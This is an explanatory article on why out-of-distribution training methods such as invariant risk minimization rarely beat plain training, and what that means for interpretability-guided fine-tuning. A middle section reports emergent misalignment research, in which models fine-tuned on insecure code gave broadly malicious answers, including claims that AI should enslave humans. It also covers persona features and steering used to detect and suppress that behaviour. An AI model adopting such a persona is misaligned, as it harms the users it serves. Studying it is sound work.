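# Why most out-of-distribution methods failed to beat plain training, and what that means for interpretability-guided fine-tuning

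## Distribution shift, plain training and fine-tuning guided by interpretability

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a model that reads X-rays may be trained on scans from one hospital and used in another, with different machines and patients. Standard theory assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution, and when they don't, error rates can rise sharply. From about 2011, researchers proposed many training methods meant to prevent this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) retested a selection of them under equal tuning and found that ordinary training did about as well as any. Newer methods with a similar aim use measurements of a language model's internal workings to control what it learns during fine-tuning. The earlier results are relevant to these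 methods because both groups face the same difficulty.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much a distribution shift can hurt a classifier in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They trained an image classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at ten locations in the American Southwest. The classifier misidentified the animal in 19.06 percent of new pictures from those locations and 41.04 percent of pictures from nine other locations in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14 and 19.56 percent, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. The locations differed mostly in scenery and light.

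### Plain training, domains and the cow on the beach

The same paper includes a picture of a cow on a beach that a commercial image tagger labelled "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of failure into the field's standard thought experiment. A training set contains photographs of cows, most on green pasture, and camels, most on sand. A network can classify most of them correctly with a simple rule that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

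Plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its correct label, $n$ the number of photographs, and $\ell$ a loss function, which is large when the prediction is bad. The formula does not include where a photograph came from.

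That missing information can matter. A domain (some papers say "environment") is a source of data with its own distribution. In the thought experiment, plain training pools photographs from two countries. Cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the cow pictures from one country and 90 percent from the other.

We can illustrate the consequence with invented numbers. Suppose that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, that each country supplies half the pictures, and that cows and camels are equally common. The background then gives the right answer in 85 percent of the pooled pictures. Suppose also that many pictures are blurry, so that the animal's shape gives the right answer in only 75 percent of pictures in every country, and that the two cues err independently. Out of 100 pictures, the background alone is right in about 21 and the shape alone is right in about 11. The rule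 with the fewest errors therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, and plain training will find it. On a coast where cows stand on sand and camels on grass nine times out of ten, the model's accuracy drops from 85 percent to 10, while a rule that used only shape would have stayed at 75.

Shape is an invariant feature in this example, meaning that its link to the label is the same in every domain. Background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its link to the label changes in other domains. The coast is the target domain, which provides data for the model's final evaluation but none for its training.

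A model can come to rely on the background even when the pictures aren't blurry and a better cue is available. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels problem into a small numerical test in which the animal's features determine the label completely, but on a scale a hundred times smaller than the background's. A classifier can ignore the background and make no errors, but it needs very large weights to pick up so faint a signal.

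### Domain generalization and its methods

Domain generalization means training on several labeled domains to do well on an unseen one, without any data from it. An early paper on the problem, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013), uses an example from Blanchard and colleagues (2011) in which each patient is a domain. An expert labels the blood cells of some patients, and the classifier must then sort the cells of new patients. Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the learner also receives unlabeled data from the target domain, such as the new patient's cells, and adjusts to it. As Muandet and colleagues point out, someone has to repeat that adjustment for every new patient.

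Researchers have tried to use those domains in several ways. Feature-matching methods train an internal representation to have a similar distribution in every domain, for instance by equalizing its mean and covariance. Reweighting methods give more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Mixing methods train on weighted averages of examples and their labels from random pairs of domains. Meta-learning methods use some training domains as stand-ins for unseen ones and favor updates that also help on the stand-ins. Invariance penalties, of which invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the best known, encourage a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) suggests that such a representation might leave out the background color in the cow example.

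All of these methods use more than the average loss, and each assumes that the target resembles the training domains in some way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that a method with no data from the target has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the target.

### Why an unseen target calls for an untestable assumption

In the blurry photograph example, the model could instead face a second target, where thick fog means that shape gives the right answer only 55 percent of the time, but the animals appear against their usual background in 95 percent of the pictures. A method that has learned to discard the background will score 75 percent on the coast, where plain training scores 10, but only 55 percent in the fog, where plain training scores 95. The training data are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which target the model will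 face or whether discarding the background was the right choice.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved results of this kind for the easier problem where the learner does get unlabeled target data. They considered the assumptions that the inputs in training and target have similar distributions, that some available classifier has low error on both, and that each input has the same distribution of labels in both. If either of the first two assumptions is dropped, the remaining ones do not guarantee success for any algorithm. They also examined the popular remedy of reweighting the training examples to resemble the target's inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

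Theorists of domain generalization have therefore had to assume a link between the training domains and the target, and their assumptions differ. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) lists several from earlier work, including a target that is a mixture of the training domains, known transformations that relate the domains, and a particular causal structure. According to *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), even if the learner is allowed some errors, a guarantee still requires assumptions that connect the region the learner observed to the region where it will be evaluated.

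Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a handful of training domains cannot confirm that such an assumption holds. In their analysis, a predictor that is optimal in every training domain will generalize if one further condition holds. One such condition is that the training domains together cover every combination of invariant and spurious factors, which for the cows means every kind of animal on every kind of ground. Another is that the representation keeps only what is invariant. Nobody can verify either condition with photographs from only two countries. A method that promotes one of them may raise the odds of success, but it can also discard information that would have been useful in the target domain. Vuong and colleagues think this is one reason the methods so often fail to beat plain training.

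### Fine-tuning and the inside of a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, is plain training again. The input is a prompt $q$, the label is a desired answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and the loss on one example is

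$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid q,\, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

which falls as the model assigns the desired answer a higher probability.

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations. A good deal of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such networks, rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) adopts, an activation vector $v$ is a weighted sum of concept directions,

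$$v=\sum_i \beta_i(v)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and the number $\beta_i(v)$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

The common way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, do this for malice. They put the same $N$ questions to a model twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful, and keep the questions for which both instructions worked. With $\mathbf h^l_{+}(q_i)$ and $\mathbf h^l_{-}(q_i)$ for the mean activations at layer $l$ over the evil and the helpful answer to question $q_i$, the direction is

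$$\mathbf e^l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf h^l_{+}(q_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf h^l_{-}(q_i).$$

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations (steering) tends to make the answers more malicious, and subtracting it tends to make them less so.

The recipe always yields a vector, even when that vector doesn't capture the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where the two sets of activations overlap heavily along the difference of their means, even though another linear classifier separates them fairly well. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with a difference of means fails when a model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

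Subtracting averages requires a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d).$$

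The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, while $f$ and $g$ are fixed simple functions. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature with its own direction in activation space. The method needs only unlabeled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses. People then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name it. The name is an interpretation that can be wrong or too narrow.

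### Emergent misalignment

The most common test case for the newer methods comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 percent.

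Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not show it. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who had asked for it (for a lesson on security, for example), did not show it on the same questions either. However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later got misaligned answers from such a model by using prompts that resembled its training data. The code alone does not determine what the model learns from it.

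Sparse autoencoders partly showed what had changed inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active. Steering the original model toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed them. These interventions are better evidence that the feature affects behavior than a correlation would be.

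If a feature like that represents something the model should not learn, training might be able to keep the model from learning it. Interpretability-guided fine-tuning is further training in which developers use measurements of a model's internal features to control what it learns. One version, preventive steering, adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training so that the model does not need to encode it in its weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes several such techniques as one operation, which it calls explaining away a concept. A developer can also subtract a feature's score from the training reward, or remove the examples in which the feature is strong.

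### Several solutions that fit equally well

Suppose now that the photographs are sharp, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background both make no errors, and new photographs from the same two countries won't show which rule a model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, like that of the blurry photographs, where using the spurious feature lowers the training error. They found underspecification in every application they examined, from medical imaging to language processing. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random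 seed that sets the starting weights, scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data but behaved quite differently on tests built to probe a shift.

Fine-tuning on insecure code poses the same kind of choice. A model that writes bad code when someone asks for code fits the 6,000 examples, and a model that is malicious in general more or less fits them too. Plain fine-tuning does not seem to pick between them by luck, since work by Soligo and others, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run, looking for a solution with equal or lower training loss and clearly better behavior elsewhere, and found no strong example. They tested a single task, and better solutions may exist that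 changing the schedule does not reach. Still, the result suggests that something has to push training toward such solutions.

To favor a different solution from plain training, a method needs information that the average loss leaves out. Domain generalization uses domain labels and relies on the assumption that whatever holds across the training domains will hold in the next one. Interpretability-guided fine-tuning uses a concept direction and a developer's judgment that the concept is unwanted, and it relies on the assumption that the direction will track the same concept on prompts nobody has tried. Neither assumption can be based on data from the target distribution, so a method of either kind may favor the wrong solution while its scores on data like the training data remain excellent.

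## Theory of when invariant risk minimization can work

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on an assumption of this kind, and theorists have worked out in some detail when it is enough. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a regression problem that one can solve by hand. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, which in turn produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

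The noise level $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first training domain and 20 in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat Y=X_1$ in both domains. The best prediction from both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Plain training on the pooled data therefore relies heavily on $X_2$, and if something disturbs $X_2$ in the target domain, the error can grow without limit.

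Two older remedies don't help here. Reweighting the domains fails because minimizing any weighted average of their losses still leads to a large weight on $X_2$. Feature matching fails because it rules out $X_1$, whose spread differs between the domains. But the coefficient of the regression on $X_1$ is the same in each domain, and IRM uses this invariance as a training objective.

### The objective and its practical form

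IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ for the average loss in domain $e$ and $\mathcal E_{tr}$ for the set of training domains. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{tr}.$$

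This problem has two levels. The outer level minimizes the total training loss, much as plain training does. The inner level is the constraint, which requires $w$ to be the best classifier for each domain on its own, given the representation. For the usual losses, this means the average label for a given feature value is the same in every domain where that value occurs. In the blurry photographs example, a representation that kept only shape would meet this requirement, but one that kept the background would not.

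Solving this exactly would mean solving every inner problem again whenever $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how the loss in domain $e$ would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. When it is zero (and the loss is convex), no rescaling would improve the predictor in that domain. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is plain training, and as $\lambda$ grows, the penalty approaches a hard constraint.

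In the regression example, the gradient penalty is smooth at the desired solution, where the representation scales $X_2$ to zero. A more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier, jumps there because the best classifier's weight on $X_2$ keeps growing as the representation shrinks $X_2$ toward zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that reducing $w$ to one number loses nothing when the whole predictor is linear. They also noted that, in general, a penalty built on linear classifiers can be zero for predictors that are not invariant. The loss term should rule out many of these predictors, but they did not settle whether it rules out all of them.

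### The Colored MNIST experiment

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRMv1 on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a random 25 percent of the labels are wrong. Every digit is colored red or green. The color agrees with the label in 80 percent of images in one training domain and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent in the target domain. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does during training, but is usually wrong in the target domain.

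| Predictor | Accuracy in training domains (%) | Accuracy in target domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Plain training on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

These are averages over ten runs, except for the last row, which follows from the label noise. Compared with plain training, IRMv1 lost almost 17 points of accuracy in the training domains and gained almost 50 in the target domain, without being given any information that color was the problem. This shows that the penalty can work in a nonlinear network. The setting was favorable, though, because the designers made the link between color and label vary across the training domains. They also chose IRMv1's hyperparameters using target results (oracle selection), which they did not do for plain training.

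### A wrong solution with no penalty

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues answered the open question about surviving solutions by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit and disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every domain. The bit $X_2$ stands for the color and disagrees with the label with a probability $\beta_e$ that varies by domain, so the pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$ describes a domain. The loss is half the squared error, and the learner has unlimited data.

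Suppose the training domains are $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, as in Colored MNIST. When the digit and color bits conflict, plain training predicts about 0.31 in the direction of the color. IRM always predicts 0.5 in the direction of the digit. If the color correlation then flips, to $(0.25, 0.9)$, plain training has a loss of 0.985 and IRM has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The linear relaxation, which IRMv1 becomes for very large $\lambda$, gives the same predictor as full IRM here.

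If the digit is more reliable, the relaxation and full IRM part ways. The training domains are now $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$:

| Predictor | Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | Loss after the flip, (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxation does worse in the flipped domain than plain training, which has no protection at all. A short calculation explains why. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied it after seeing an early version of the paper. Write the predictor as $\varphi=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$ be the correlations of digit and color with the label. The penalty is zero in domain $e$ when $\mathbb E[(\varphi-Y)\varphi]=0$, which works out to

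$$\big(w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1\big)+b_e\,w_2\,\big(2a\,w_1-1\big)=0 .$$

Since $b_e$ differs between the domains, the equation can hold in both only if $w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1$ and $w_2(2a\,w_1-1)$ are both zero. Setting $w_2=0$ leaves the constant zero and the invariant predictor $\varphi=a\,x_1$. However, $w_1=1/(2a)$ works too, and it comes with a nonzero weight on color:

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4a^2}} .$$

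For $\alpha=0.1$ we have $a=0.8$, so $w_1=0.625$ and $w_2\approx\pm0.33$. The relaxation selects the solution with a positive color weight because that solution has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

The penalty fails to exclude the wrong predictor because it checks only one average per domain. In the domain $(0.1, 0.2)$, the label averages 0.946 when both bits are $+1$, and the predictor outputs 0.956. When the digit bit is $+1$ and the color bit is $-1$, the label averages 0.385 and the predictor outputs 0.294. The output is slightly too high in the first case, which is more common, and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in the average. In the domain $(0.1, 0.25)$, the correct values are 0.929 and 0.5, so both errors are larger, but they still cancel. Full IRM would reject this predictor because the same output goes with different average labels in the two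 domains.

The relaxation still yields the wrong solution however many domains of the same kind we add, as long as the color disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time in each. This can happen only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, because otherwise the square root is not real. Colored MNIST has 25 percent label noise, which is outside those ranges, so the original experiment could not have revealed the problem.

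In the table, plain training, full IRM and the relaxation all follow the digit whenever the bits conflict, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images built to match this case, IRMv1 did about as well as plain training. Its disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and color separately. The example shows that a training method can drive a measurable proxy for invariance to zero without achieving invariance, though I would not read it as evidence that IRMv1 usually does harm. A concept direction used in fine-tuning is also a proxy, in this case for a concept, and could be optimized with the same result.

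Full IRM can also fail, in a different way. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two features. A given value of either feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, but one feature is zero, and so uninformative, more often in some domains than in others. If that feature is often informative in the training domains, IRM selects it, and the resulting predictor does no better than a constant in the worst target domains, where the feature is rarely informative.

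### Counting domains against spurious features

Two bits leave little room for spurious features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, allow many. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

The vector $z_c$ holds the invariant features, whose mean and variance are the same in every domain. The vector $z_e$ holds $d_e$ spurious (or "environmental") features, whose mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the domain. The function $f$ combines the two vectors into the observed input without losing information. The learner again has unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains.

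Suppose $f$ and the representation are linear. When $E>d_e$, every nontrivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$ and the domain means are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes the training loss subject to this constraint, so in this case its optimum relies on spurious features.

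The reason is a matter of equations and unknowns. The best linear classifier for a single Gaussian feature of this kind gives it a weight of twice its mean divided by its variance. A direction $p$ in the space of spurious features will therefore look invariant if that ratio is the same in every training domain:

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training domain } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is some constant. Each domain contributes one equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ entries to adjust.

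Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1, and their means are $(3,1)$ in one training domain and $(1,3)$ in another. Each feature's mean changes between domains, but their sum has a mean of 4 in both, so IRM can use the sum without violating its constraint. In a target domain with mean $(-3,1)$, the sum has a mean of $-2$, and its link to the label is reversed. If that domain had been among the training domains, no combination of the two features would have looked invariant in all three.

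Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that when $E\le d_e$, a solution can satisfy the constraint using only spurious features. It makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every domain where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ and a mild condition on class balance holds. The inequality means that the combination of spurious features that appears stable must separate the classes better than the invariant features do. This is easier to achieve when there are many more spurious dimensions than domains.

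Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the linear case. For inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, about $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently diverse training domains ensure that invariance across them extends to all domains. The networks for Colored MNIST take 392 numbers as input, so a representation with a single output would need nearly 800 domains by this formula. The experiment succeeded with two, which is why they call their theorem pessimistic. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues goes further by also covering what happens when there are too few domains. But it assumes a linear setting with Gaussian features, and Colored MNIST, which has one spurious bit, comes close to satisfying $E>d_e$ anyway.

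### A near-optimal solution that fails far away

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that adding domains does not necessarily constrain nonlinear solutions the way it constrains linear ones. They construct a nonlinear predictor that is nearly optimal under the IRMv1 objective but behaves like a plainly trained predictor outside the training domains.

The construction relies on the fact that, when $d_e$ is large, a Gaussian sample with unit variance in $d_e$ dimensions nearly always lies at a distance close to $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean. A ball around the mean with a slightly larger radius, $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ with $\epsilon>1$, therefore contains almost every sample. The construction places such a ball around the mean of each class in each training domain. When an input's spurious features fall inside one of the balls, the representation returns only the invariant features. Otherwise, it returns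 all the features, and the classifier uses them as plain training would.

The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big).$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, only about three training examples in a hundred trillion fall outside the balls around the training means. Inside the balls, the predictor matches the ideal invariant one. Its gradient penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, and no realistic sample would contain an example that distinguishes the two predictors. In a target domain whose mean lies somewhat farther than the ball's radius from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like one from plain training. If the link between the spurious features and the label has reversed strongly enough in that domain, the predictor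 is wrong more than 97 percent of the time, minus a small correction for the few inputs that land in a ball.

This proves that a bad solution exists, but gradient descent may not find it, and it would be odd for a network to learn a representation that switches abruptly at the edge of a ball. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example depends on domains that barely overlap, which lets a representation memorize where the training data lie. Still, the objective does not exclude such a solution, so if IRMv1 avoids it in practice, that is because of the architecture or the optimizer. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training domains that covered the space well enough to prevent this failure would probably let plain training succeed too. They extend their results to several other methods that IRM inspired, including one that penalizes differences in loss between domains.

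### What happens with limited data

All these results assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance makes every correlation differ slightly between domains, so a strict constraint rules out predictors that are in fact invariant. Kamath and colleagues simulate this by slightly changing the parameters of the two-bit problem. In the domains $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, both IRM and its relaxation find the invariant predictor. When the domains are changed to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$, the relaxation returns the constant zero predictor.

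IRMv1 tolerates sampling error better because its penalty is soft. With a small or moderate $\lambda$, it gives nearly the same answer on both sets of domains, but past a certain strength the answer on the noisy set collapses to zero. $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the spurious feature but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and the right value depends on the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

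IRMv1 has another problem when a network is large enough to fit every training example exactly. For the square loss, the penalty in each domain is the square of the average of $(\Phi-Y)\Phi$. An exact fit makes $\Phi-Y$ zero on every example, so the penalty is zero whatever features the network uses. IRMv1 therefore doesn't favor one exact fit over another. For example, the background rule and the shape rule both have zero penalty on the sharp photographs from the previous section.

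### Conditions under which IRM has an advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether IRM should beat plain training depends on how the shift arises. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between domains but the probability of each label given the full input does not. If the model class contains the right predictor and every domain covers all possible inputs, plain training and IRM both converge to that predictor with similar amounts of data, so neither has a clear advantage.

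IRM has an advantage when the probability of the label given the full input changes between domains. This happens when the input contains an effect of the label, like $X_2$ in the regression example, or when a hidden common cause (a confounder) influences both the label and some feature. Plain training is then biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRM with a relaxed constraint comes within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal predictor, using a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. A later version of the paper corrects an error in the proof for the linear case without changing the main findings. The guarantee requires diverse domains, and for polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ input dimensions, the number of domains has to grow as $n^p$.

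Their experiments are consistent with this division. They built four versions of Colored MNIST and trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images. IRM and plain training performed about equally on the version where the color correlation came from selecting which images to include, a form of covariate shift. IRM did better on the other three: the original, where the color is an effect of the label, one with a confounder, and one that combined the two. With a confounder, though, IRM's error rate was 45 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent from guessing, while plain training's was 70 percent.

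This matters for photographs that people have labeled. The annotator looks at the picture and names the animal, so the distribution of labels given the whole picture should be much the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point in a dialogue at the end of their paper and give it as a reason why plain training does so well in ordinary supervised learning. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect IRM to beat plain training on such data. It doesn't guarantee that plain training will succeed either, because the guarantee requires training domains that cover all inputs, and neither method can learn what a cow on a beach looks like from a training set without beaches.

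Whether a shortcut learned by plain training does any damage depends on the target domain. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, distinguishes learning a shortcut from being harmed by it, using a two-bit model like the one above. The paper analyzes regularized logistic regression under plain training and does not study IRM. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation of the invariant feature with the label, $\bar\rho_{train}$ the average correlation of the spurious feature with the label across the training domains, and $\rho_{test}$ that correlation in the target domain.

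If the invariant feature is perfect ($\gamma=1$), plain training gives the spurious feature some weight, but less than the invariant one, and makes no errors in any domain. If the invariant feature is noisy, the classifier switches to the spurious feature when $\bar\rho_{train}>\gamma$. Its error rate in the target domain is $(1-\rho_{test})/2$, compared with $(1-\gamma)/2$ for a rule that uses the invariant feature. The blurry photographs are an example of the noisy case, with $\gamma=0.5$, $\bar\rho_{train}=0.7$ and, on the coast, $\rho_{test}=-0.8$.

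Li also simulates a case with $\gamma=0.55$ and $\bar\rho_{train}=0.80$. By the formula, the shortcut is wrong 65 percent of the time in a target with $\rho_{test}=-0.30$ and 15 percent of the time in one with $\rho_{test}=0.70$. The invariant rule is wrong 22.5 percent of the time in both. Removing the shortcut helps in the first target and hurts in the second, so an average over many natural targets could easily show no gain.

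### Repairs to the objective

Some later work adds a term to IRM to widen the conditions under which it succeeds. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds an information bottleneck, which pushes the representation to keep as little information about the input as the task allows. The paper calls invariant features fully informative if the spurious features add nothing about the label once the invariant ones are known, and partially informative if the spurious features still add something in the training domains.

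The bottleneck helps most in the fully informative case, where a predictor can use the background and the shape together without making errors, so the invariance constraint doesn't rule it out. Compression favors dropping the background, because the background takes up information without improving the predictions. In the paper's linear classification model, IRM and plain training need the spurious features to take the same range of values in training and target. With the bottleneck, both succeed without that requirement. In the partially informative case, compression alone is insufficient and the invariance constraint is needed. Combining the two is the only method in the comparison that succeeds in both cases, and the paper recommends it when it isn't known which case applies.

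The guarantee still requires the invariant features to cover the same range in training and target. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider this a strong assumption and show that success is possible without it. They also describe two ways the combined method, like IRM itself, can still fail to find the invariant features. Their own fix provably recovers these features, even from a single domain, but it requires counterfactual inference, meaning information about how the label would change if part of the input were changed. This information in effect replaces domain labels, and someone has to supply it correctly.

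### Whether real data meet the conditions

The theorems establish what is possible and impossible under stated models, but not how often real data fit those models. Someone with photographs from three countries does not know how many independent ways the backgrounds differ, and so can't compare $E$ with $d_e$. If each of the ten training locations in the camera-trap study counts as a domain, the linear theorem's guarantee for IRM would hold only if fewer than ten dimensions described all the spurious variation in scenery and light, which seems unlikely.

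Real collections often have even fewer domains. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site at first collects notes from patients who are likely to have the problem, then switches to its ordinary patients. A program that has learned the site's writing style will then overestimate how common the problem is there. The source of the notes is a common cause of text and label, so this resembles the confounded case in which IRM can have an advantage. But there are only two sites, and the notes' vocabulary, abbreviations and layout could all reveal the source.

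Experiments designed around IRM tend to use data constructed to meet its conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, states that IRM's success depends on spurious correlations that vary across the training domains while the useful ones stay fixed, and it deliberately creates training sets with that property. This is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but the results can't show how often data from a hospital or a photo archive would vary this way. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the practical problem as doubly underspecified, since a learner sees only some of the domains and only finitely many examples from each. Collecting more examples from the same domains would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't make up for the missing domains.

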